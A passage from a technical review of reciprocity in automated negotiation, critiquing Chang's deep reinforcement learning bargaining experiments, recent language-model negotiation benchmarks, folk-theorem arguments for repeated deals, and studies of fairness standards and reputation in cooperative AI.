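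Herbert Chang's 2020 dissertation, *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is the most direct study of such a learner against tit-for-tat. Chang concluded that the learner exploited simple opponents and learned to cooperate with a more sophisticated one, but the experiments don't fully support the claim about cooperation.

### Two networks and three issues

Chang's learner consists of two neural networks. One decides whether to accept the opponent's latest offer, and if it refuses, the other makes a counteroffer. Both networks take only the latest offer and the round number as input. The reward is the learner's own utility from the deal, or −1 if the parties have not agreed after 20 rounds.

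The parties divide three issues, X, Y and Z, and can split each one in any proportion. The learner's weights are 1, 2 and 3, and the opponent's are 3, 2 and 1, so each party can earn up to 6 points. Some possible deals are:

| Learner's share of X, Y, Z | Learner's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 3 | 3 |
| None of X, half of Y, all of Z | 4 | 4 |
| None of X, all of Y and Z | 5 | 3 |
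| All of X and Y, none of Z | 3 | 1 |

The deal worth 4 points to each party is the Nash point. The last deal is wasteful because each party gets the issue it cares about least.

### Against the clock

To explore, the bidding network draws each offer at random from a probability distribution centered on its current best guess. Chang compared three distributions in 400 games against a linear opponent, without discounting:

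| Distribution | Learner's average points | Average rounds | Average distance from Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 3.59 | 10.1 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 4.99 | 11.0 | 0.08 |
| Cauchy | 5.05 | 14.7 | 0.22 |

A player who knew the schedule could wait until round 19, give up a tenth of issue X and earn 5.9. The Cauchy version came closest to that result. Most of its draws fall near the best guess, but a few fall far from it, which helps the network find better offers.

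The learner also found out how to trade. When it had to give something up, it varied its demand mostly on X, where each point it lost gained the opponent three.

"Exploited" is a strong word for some of these results. With the normal distribution, most deals gave the learner all of Y and Z and the opponent all of X. The opponent then got about 3 points, as much as it would get from splitting every issue in half and one point less than at the Nash point.

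A separate experiment tested only the accepting network. The opponent again followed a linear schedule, this time with a discount factor of 0.94. When the opponent chose at random among packages that met its current demand, the learner averaged 1.84 points after discounting. When the opponent conceded first on the issue it valued least, the learner averaged 2.61. The accepted deals were also closer to the Nash point, averaging 0.46 points away instead of 1.64.

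### Against two versions of tit-for-tat

Chang then trained the networks without discounting against relative tit-for-tat, which copies percentage changes issue by issue. The learner's bids converged on all of Y and Z and none of X, and it earned more than 3 points.

The imitator's offers moved away from the Pareto frontier. The learner preferred to concede on X, which mattered little to it, and the imitator responded with concessions on X, which mattered a lot to the imitator. Chang takes the result as a sign that the learner adapted to its opponent. But a deal worth 3 points to the learner can be worth anything from 1 to 5 points to the imitator, so the learner's score alone does not show how badly the imitator did.

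The other opponent, which Chang calls Bayesian tit-for-tat, resembles Nice Tit for Tat but does not aim for the Nash point. It estimates the learner's weights by averaging the shares the learner has asked for, which is simpler than the Bayesian method of Hindriks and Tykhonov.

This run included discounting. Early in training, the learner bid more or less at random. By epoch 1,450, it was reaching deals near the Nash point in four moves.

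### Against itself

Chang also let the learner play both sides. In a simplified game over a single sum, the proposer could either offer an even split or ask to keep 90%. Proposers began each game by asking for 90% and became more likely to offer an even split as the game went on. In a version where the sum grew by 30% each round, the players learned to wait until close to round 20, when the sum had grown about 146-fold. By then, 53% of the offers were even splits.

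With all three issues and a discount factor of 0.95, the bidding side at first took most of the value because the accepting side agreed to almost anything. Around epoch 1,600, the accepting side began to let negotiations fail. Both sides' rewards fell to −1, and the bidding side then made fairer offers.

Chang calls this a non-credible threat, since refusing a poor offer leaves the refuser worse off too. That is true within one game, but the same two networks played each other thousands of times, and refusals in some games led to better offers in later ones. Training therefore worked much like a series of negotiations, in which a refusal that hurts the refuser at first can benefit it later.

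### Did the learner learn to cooperate?

The learner is rewarded only for its own points, so "cooperation" can describe only the outcome. It is an open question whether the learner acquired a cooperative way of bargaining or took the best deal it could find from this opponent.

The clock experiment with discounting supports the simpler explanation. Against a linear opponent that chose its packages well but did not reciprocate, the learner also reached deals within half a point of the Nash point on average. Efficient offers and a penalty for delay were enough to produce these deals. A selfish player with a discount factor of 0.9 who receives an offer worth 4 gains by waiting one more round only if the next offer is worth more than 4.44.

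Discounting also makes it hard to compare the two tit-for-tat runs. Chang changed both the opponent and the discounting between them, and attributes the quick agreement with Bayesian tit-for-tat to discounting. Without a run against relative tit-for-tat under the same discounting, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the opponent.

Another problem is that the rules in both runs allowed only the learner to accept a bid. The learner could therefore offer the opponent anything without having to deliver it.

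Suppose the opponent first demands all 6 points, then scales its demand by the ratio of what the learner's last two bids were worth to it. If those bids were worth 2 and then 3 points, the demand falls to 4, and the learner's best package at that level is the Nash deal. If the second bid instead offers the opponent all 6 points, the demand falls to 2, and the learner can take a package worth 5.33. In an ordinary negotiation, the opponent would accept the 6 points. A selfish player who knew this trick would not stop at the Nash point, so the result may partly reflect what the learner failed to discover.

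Chang acknowledges that the study covers only one set of preferences. That set was unusually convenient, because the issues that mattered least to the opponent were the ones the learner valued most. An opponent that wrongly believed the learner cared equally about all three issues would still give up Z first and then Y. At a demand of 4 points, it would offer exactly the Nash deal.

If the learner's weights were 2, 3 and 1 instead, the same mistaken opponent would give away all of Z and half of Y, worth 2.5 points to the learner. An opponent that knew the weights would give away all of Y, worth 3 points to the learner, while losing the same number of its own points. The tested preferences therefore show little about whether the learner can make clear to an opponent what it wants.

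Finally, the networks do not remember earlier offers, so this learner could not tell an opponent that had just conceded from one that had made the same offer all along. For the same reason, it could not play tit-for-tat itself, though it could learn that a certain kind of bid in round 2 tends to bring a good offer in round 3.

A better test would let both sides accept offers, keep discounting the same, and vary the preferences. The tester could then pair the trained learner with an opponent that concedes unconditionally. If the learner took everything, it would have learned a useful way to handle one reciprocator rather than a general tendency to cooperate.

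### Does training against a clock carry over?

Chang trained the learner separately against the tit-for-tat opponents, so the results do not show how a learner trained against time-based opponents would do against tit-for-tat. Without discounting, the learner earned about 84% of the possible points from time-based opponents by keeping its demands high and waiting. That strategy earns little from an opponent that imitates it, so such a learner would probably do poorly.

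Testing this requires training one learner against schedules and another against reciprocators, then running each against both kinds of opponent without further training. None of the later studies described here reports such a comparison, and few report results by type of opponent.

*Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* compares its learner with an earlier one that had trained and competed against single opponents. Both learners trained against a set of baseline opponents for two million steps, repeated with ten random seeds, and then played 1,000 games against each opponent. The paper reports the scores for each opponent separately, which shows whether a learner does well against some and badly against others. But the learners had already met these opponents in training, so the scores do not measure how well they handle an unfamiliar kind of opponent.

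*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that training can fail to carry over under a different kind of change. The paper simulates a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiate prices. Each shipper bargains with every carrier at once, and a matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. Nine negotiating programs competed on both sides of the market.

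One of these programs had learned only from isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, it found a match in only 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. A second learner, trained against rivals, found a match more than 91% of the time in every condition, but as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues traced these low earnings to a mismatch between the inputs it received in training and in the tournament.

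This supports a general warning about narrow training but offers little evidence about reciprocity. The first learner failed because it faced competition, not because its bargaining partners began to return concessions. Under the rules, a program that took back a concession also forfeited that negotiation, so the most a reciprocator could do to retaliate was stop conceding.

Since 2025, more of this research has involved training language models, usually against other language models. These opponents react to offers, but without a specified rule. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters to bargain over a price. The models first imitated examples and then practiced against one fixed frontier model.

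Imitation roughly doubled the share of the available gains that the models captured, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals but reversed part of the increase in the models' share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. After the imitation stage, the models' share also varied less between cheap and expensive items, and this effect did carry over to unfamiliar opponents. The researchers recommend training future models against more diverse opponents.

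A negotiator can also learn things from a reactive opponent that it cannot learn from one that follows a schedule. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer first learned that lower prices bring higher rewards. Its opening offers were so low that the seller kept walking away, and the talks were deadlocked between training iterations 12 and 20. The buyer then raised its opening offers slightly and began to reach deals again.

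In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small language models learned to protect what mattered most to them and concede on the rest. The share of games in which they conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%, and the share in which they strongly protected their own value rose from 17.3% to 24.2%. Conceding on low-priority issues should work well with a reciprocator that judges concessions by what it gains. But the results are grouped by task, so they do not show whether the models conceded more selectively with partners who returned concessions.

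### Language models and counterparts that react

*TERMS-Bench*, published in May 2026, comes closer to separating opponents by type. It tested 13 language models in price negotiations against scripted counterparts, some of which reacted more strongly than others to the model's recent offers. The script determines how each counterpart sets its prices, and a separate language model only puts its decisions into words.

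These counterparts are behaviour-based, but they concede less when the model has recently conceded more, which is not tit-for-tat. Suppose the model has been giving up 10% of the price range per round, and a neutral counterpart is still $40 from its reservation value. The model's concessions reduce the counterpart's next concession by $2 if the counterpart is less reactive and by $3.60 if it is more reactive. *TERMS-Bench* calls the setting that controls this "concession-reciprocity", although the setting makes the counterpart exploit concessions instead of returning them.

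Ten of the 13 models did slightly better against the more reactive counterparts. The largest difference was 0.029, for Claude Opus 4.6, which captured 0.694 of the available gains overall. No single model's difference was statistically significant. The pattern across all the models was significant on one test and narrowly missed significance on a cruder one. When *TERMS-Bench* repeated the comparison for 11 models with prices based on Amazon products, all 11 did better against the more reactive counterparts, three of them significantly. Claude Opus 4.6's difference grew from 0.029 to 0.054, and GPT-5.5's grew from 0.008 to 0.059.

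Some models opened high and held firm while others quickly accepted a compromise, and each kept broadly the same style with every kind of counterpart. Their estimates of the counterpart's hidden traits did not improve over ten rounds and sometimes got worse. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the best possible estimate of those traits closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of a near-ideal player.

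The counterparts' tone had a clearer effect. Every model captured less when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues to its attitude than when they were neutral, with losses from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. *TERMS-Bench* suggests that warm messages led the models to concede too much. If so, they made real concessions in return for friendly words alone.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and action when language models bargained over several issues. Models told the other side's preferences used them accurately and early in their reasoning. But they often offered what the other side wanted without asking for enough in return on their own most important issues. The better-informed side often got less for its concessions than the other side did.

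Cosentino and colleagues then required the models to say what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient, so a model can evidently describe a fair exchange without bargaining well enough to get one.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will close this gap. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with human negotiators and found little variety in the models' strategies and no improvement with better models. The larger comparison in *TERMS-Bench* found big differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 3.7 times as much of the available gains as GPT-4o-mini, which did worse than a simple rule that conceded 30% of its remaining room with each offer.

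Some programs are stronger than simple rules, however. In the freight market, nine language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters faced the two best specialized programs, one that calculated the price with the highest expected value and one that had learned by imitation. The language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of them, deepseek-r1:70b, found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding the 90-second time limit on the researchers' workstation, so its result reflects the hardware more than its bargaining ability. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues did not test the much larger frontier models.

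None of these experiments pits a language model against a scripted tit-for-tat player in a single negotiation. Researchers can also ask a language model to play tit-for-tat, as *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) does for repeated negotiations. The model's instructions are to cooperate if the opponent cooperates and not to otherwise, but they don't define cooperation. One model might treat a lower price as cooperation and another a polite message, so a tester would have to check which behavior the model reciprocates.

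## Reciprocity across a series of negotiations

In a one-time negotiation, a buyer who feels cheated can do nothing about it after signing. If the buyer and supplier renew the contract every year, the buyer can bargain harder next time, and the supplier has to weigh that before pressing its advantage.

### What future dealings can sustain

Suppose each renewal is worth 100 to the two parties together and they have agreed to split it evenly. Each year, either party can keep to its share or press for more. The buyer's payoff comes first:

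| | Supplier keeps to its share | Supplier presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer keeps to its share** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **Buyer presses** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If only one party presses, it gets 80, the other gets nothing, and the quarrel wastes the remaining 20. If they negotiate for only one year, both press, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and each gets 20.

Now suppose that once either side presses, both press every year after that. If d is the weight of next year's payoff relative to this year's, keeping to the even split is worth 50/(1 − d). Pressing yields 80 this year and 20 every year after, which is worth 80 + 20d/(1 − d). Keeping to the split is at least as good if d is 0.5 or more.

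The same threat can sustain unequal splits. If the payoffs from pressing stay the same, a party will settle for a share s as long as

s ≥ 80 − 60d

When d is 0.9, any split from 26–74 to 74–26 will hold. As d approaches 1, the smallest share that can hold falls toward 20, which is what each party gets when both press.

This is an example of the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. In the simple version that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that each of them prefers to some equilibrium of the game played once. As *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) points out, the theorem establishes which outcomes the players can sustain but doesn't predict which one they will reach. The calculation doesn't favor a 50–50 split over a 30–70 split.

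Tit-for-tat makes a weaker threat, because it stops retaliating once the other side gives way. A party can press one year and give way the next, collecting 80 and then 0. Two years of its agreed share are worth s(1 + d), so tit-for-tat holds that party to the agreement only if

s ≥ 80/(1 + d)

Tit-for-tat now sustains an even split only if d is at least 0.6. When d is 0.9, it sustains only splits that give each side at least 42, and no party would accept 30, however patient. The credibility problem from the prisoner's dilemma also remains, because a victim with d above 0.6 would rather overlook a single offense than start a cycle of retaliation.

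Real contracts often also carry over from one year to the next. In the model of *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), this year's division affects the status quo for future bargaining. A concession can then lower its maker's payoff in later years too, because the next negotiation starts from a worse position.

### Two reciprocators with different standards

A party can "keep to its share" in this game only because the parties agreed on the shares beforehand. The prisoner's dilemma needs no such agreement, since its rules define one move as cooperation. In a series of negotiations, tit-for-tat needs a standard for what counts as a fair deal, and reasonable parties can have different standards.

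Take the buyer and supplier from the running example, and suppose again that the buyer can get a deal worth 0.60 elsewhere, this time every year. The buyer considers the Nash point fair. Given the outside offer, that is €1,500 with delivery in one week, worth 0.85 to the buyer and 0.35 to the supplier. The supplier considers it fair to choose the deal with the largest combined utility, which is €2,000 with delivery in one week, worth 0.70 to each. Both play tit-for-tat from year to year, and each makes only one final demand a year:

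| Year | Buyer demands | Supplier demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1,500, 1 week | €2,000, 1 week | No deal |
| 2 | €1,000, 1 week | €2,000, 3 weeks | No deal |
| 3 | €1,000, 1 week | €2,000, 3 weeks | No deal |

In the first year, each party opens with an offer it considers cooperative and thinks the other is asking for too much. In the second year, each retaliates by demanding its best deal, which confirms the other's suspicion. Either party's idea of a fair deal would have left both better off than no deal, by at least 0.10 a year for the buyer and 0.35 for the supplier.

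The usual remedies for retaliation don't help much here. If the buyer forgives the supplier and resumes cooperating, it will again demand €1,500, which is what offended the supplier. Contrition doesn't work either, because neither party thinks it has done anything wrong. One side misreads a concession when it doesn't know what the other wants, but these two could know each other's preferences exactly and still quarrel.

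### Tit-for-tat in more complicated games

Lerer and Peysakhovich extended tit-for-tat to games with many possible moves in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, first trains one strategy that maximizes the players' combined reward and another that is selfish. It defines cooperation as playing the first and uses the second as punishment.

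The agent compares what its partner gained from each move with what the partner would have gained by cooperating, and keeps a running total of the excess, called the debit. If the debit grows too large, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough to make the partner's deviation unprofitable, and then cooperates again.

One of the test games, Coins, shows why the agent needs this calculation. Two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's color. A single step towards the wrong coin may be harmless, so the agent has to judge moves by their consequences. According to Lerer and Peysakhovich, the method cooperates with copies of itself, resists exploitation and gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

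The method does not specify how the players should divide the gains from cooperation. This matters a great deal when the policy with the highest total reward favors one side, but hardly at all in Coins, where the players have symmetric roles and the best joint policy is for each to collect its own coins.

### When fair-minded agents punish each other

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied that situation. They were concerned with companies that train negotiating systems separately, each with its own idea of fairness, and then let them deal with each other. Their simplest example is a game in which two players must choose the same option, B or S, to get anything:

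| | Second player chooses B | Second player chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| **First player chooses B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player chooses S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A player who wants the highest total will choose B, and one who wants the worse-off player to get as much as possible will choose S. A player who follows the Nash standard, which seeks the highest product of the two payoffs, will prefer to decide between B and S by tossing a coin that both players can see. The players then average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either option alone. All three standards are impartial, in the sense that swapping the players' names would not change the result.

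Stastny and colleagues changed approximate Markov tit-for-tat so that its cooperative policy could follow any chosen standard. They tried two standards, total reward and total reward minus a penalty for inequality. They then compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained separately. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In two games where cooperation could favor one side, these agents did somewhat worse if they shared a standard and much worse if they did not.

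The failure took a different form in each game. In the B-or-S game, agents with clashing standards kept choosing different options and earning nothing, but the method did not treat this as defection. The other game was a new version of Coins, in which the players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together. Always doing this gives the highest total reward but favors one player. A standard that penalizes inequality lets the other player sometimes take a separate coin alone. An agent whose only standard was total reward classified some of these moves as defection and punished them.

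As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable standards. The agent starts with one and picks again from the set if its partner seems to be following a different standard. It punishes only behavior that it still classifies as defection. In the B-or-S game, if two such agents accept both standards, choose between them at random and notice a mismatch immediately, they lose only one round on average before they agree.

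The table shows the results for the new version of Coins. A score of 0 means a complete breakdown, and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

| One player accepts | Other accepts total reward | Other accepts less inequality | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total reward** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

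The pairing that scored 0.12 rose to 0.69 when one player became flexible and to 0.91 when the other did. It scored 0.92 when the players instead swapped standards. Standards probably clash only when each player holds the one that favors itself. If the player who gains more from the shared coins is the one who cares about inequality, neither player asks for more than the other would allow.

The score of 0.12 may also overstate how much damage ordinary tit-for-tat would do. Stastny and colleagues replaced the selfish punishment in the original method with one that minimizes the other player's reward. A milder punishment would probably have left both players with more reward.

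### The price of being flexible

A flexible agent avoids breakdowns, but a stubborn partner can take advantage of it. An agent that accepts both standards will end up following whichever one its partner insists on. In the B-or-S game, suppose the first player can insist on B and the second on S, or either can accept both. If two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either option, their average payoffs per round after settling are:

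| | Second player insists on S | Second player is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **First player insists on B** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First player is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists. The players therefore end up disputing who should be flexible rather than the deal itself.

Stastny and colleagues prove that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose two pairs of strategies are both equilibria, each the best by a different standard. If one player follows the first pair and the other follows the second, each player earns at most what it would get in whichever equilibrium is worse for it. In the B-or-S game, the limits are 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. A strategy that does better than this against a player with a different standard is no longer part of an equilibrium, so another player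 can exploit it.

The experiments also assume that each agent knows the other's rewards. A supplier whose costs are unknown to the buyer could accept the buyer's standard of fairness and still get a better deal by exaggerating those costs, so agreeing on a standard is useful only if the parties can check whether a deal meets it.

### Reputation with third parties

In the cases so far, the injured party retaliates. A negotiator may also care about what other people will learn from a deal. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) examined this in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, using a game with only one offer. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Yet in experiments, most people offer 40% to 50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%.

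Nowak and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players. Each player had a usual offer, p, and a minimum it would accept, q. In each generation, it played an average of 50 games as proposer and 50 as responder. Players who earned more had more offspring, which inherited their p and q with small random changes. Whenever a responder accepted an offer, a fraction w of the population found out. Proposers then offered that responder their usual amount or the lowest amount they knew it had accepted, whichever was smaller. They occasionally tried a slightly lower offer.

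When nobody learned about past deals, offers and the minimums responders would accept fell close to zero. As players became more likely to learn about past deals (higher w), both rose to nearly half of the total, with the minimum slightly below the offer. Refusing a low offer cost the responder money in that game but protected it from low offers later.

A simpler version in which proposers can offer only 40% or 10% shows how this works. Suppose nobody knows anyone's history. As long as everyone offers 40%, players who offer 40% but would accept 10% earn as much as fair players, who offer and demand 40%. The number of players who would accept 10% can therefore grow by chance until low offers become profitable and take over.

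Suppose the risk of discovery reduces the average offer to a soft player from 40% to 30%. Fair players then earn more than soft ones, which stops the drift. In a population with only fair players and players who offer and accept 10%, fair players take over if they make up more than 30% of it at the start. Without information about past deals, they would need to make up more than 40%.

The simulation is better at explaining why offers rise than why they stop at half. Nowak and colleagues did not allow a player to demand more as a responder than it kept as a proposer, so p and q could not add up to more than 1. They note that without this rule, proposers with perfect information would end up offering almost everything, because the responder's known minimum would in effect determine the offer. The even split therefore depends partly on a standard of fairness that the researchers built into the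 model.

This kind of reputation differs from direct reciprocity such as tit-for-tat, in which a supplier who treats a buyer badly can expect that buyer to retaliate. In the simulation, the same two players don't have to meet again, and future proposers use a responder's record to decide how little they can offer. They do not punish stingy proposers or reward generous ones. Accepting a poor offer therefore leads to worse offers later, even though it might look cooperative.

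Reputation can make a refusal worthwhile even in a one-time deal, if others hear about it. If the terms stay confidential, a refusal influences only the other party. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares its networks' learned refusals with reputation-based strategies, but the same two networks met in every game, which is closer to direct reciprocity.

### Language models that meet again

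*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, published in February 2026, tests whether language models improve when they bargain with the same partner repeatedly. In its main game, a seller with a production cost of 43 meets a buyer with a budget of 63, and neither knows the other's figure. They have up to ten turns to agree on a price. Each episode starts with a summary of the earlier prices and the model's own rewards.

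The researchers first gave each of two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash one of seven prompts, which told the model to be cunning, pretend to be desperate, act rationally, play tit-for-tat, insist on fairness, react emotionally or brainstorm several strategies before choosing one. They tried all 49 pairings and found that no prompt was consistently best. Most pairings showed little change between the first five and last five of 20 episodes, even though the models were told to learn from their history.

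The paper also proves that no strategy is best against every possible opponent. The proof relies on an artificial opponent that accepts a deal only if it comes with one particular message, like a password, so it gives little evidence of how much ordinary opponents differ.

In the proposed improvement, the agent drafts five replies based on different strategies before each turn. It simulates how the negotiation would end after each reply, with a second model playing the opponent based on the record of earlier episodes. The agent then sends the reply with the best simulated result. The table shows how much this raised Gemini's average reward against three other models, compared with letting Gemini think for longer. The figures appear to be percentage points of the 20 available.

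| Opponent | Rehearsal, as buyer | Rehearsal, as seller | Longer thinking, as buyer | Longer thinking, as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.9 | +4.9 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3 | +5.4 | +4.1 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | +5.6 | +5.2 | −2.2 | +1.7 |

Rehearsal helped against all three, but the differences between opponents mean little because the margins of error are between 2.3 and 3.6 points. The opponents were chosen to compare models, not bargaining styles, so these results do not show how well rehearsal works against an opponent that reciprocates.

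The study also does not establish that the model with the tit-for-tat prompt reciprocated. The prompt does not define cooperation, and it does not mention cooperating first or retaliating for earlier episodes. Fair treatment would also be hard for the model to recognize. The even split is a price of 53, but a seller who guessed that the buyer's budget was 73 would put it at 58 and might judge an honest offer of 53 to be unfair.

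The lack of change between early and late episodes doesn't show whether the models reciprocated, because averages over five episodes would look much the same if they ignored each other, cooperated throughout or took turns retaliating. The models also knew how many episodes remained, so both could tell when the threat of retaliation would end.

A direct test would give the seller one of two histories, one in which a scripted buyer has paid 53 and one in which it has refused to pay more than 46. A seller that only learns from experience should ask for less after the second history, because it expects the buyer to pay less, while a seller that retaliates should ask for more. Running the same test with the rational prompt would show whether the words "tit-for-tat" had changed the model's behavior.
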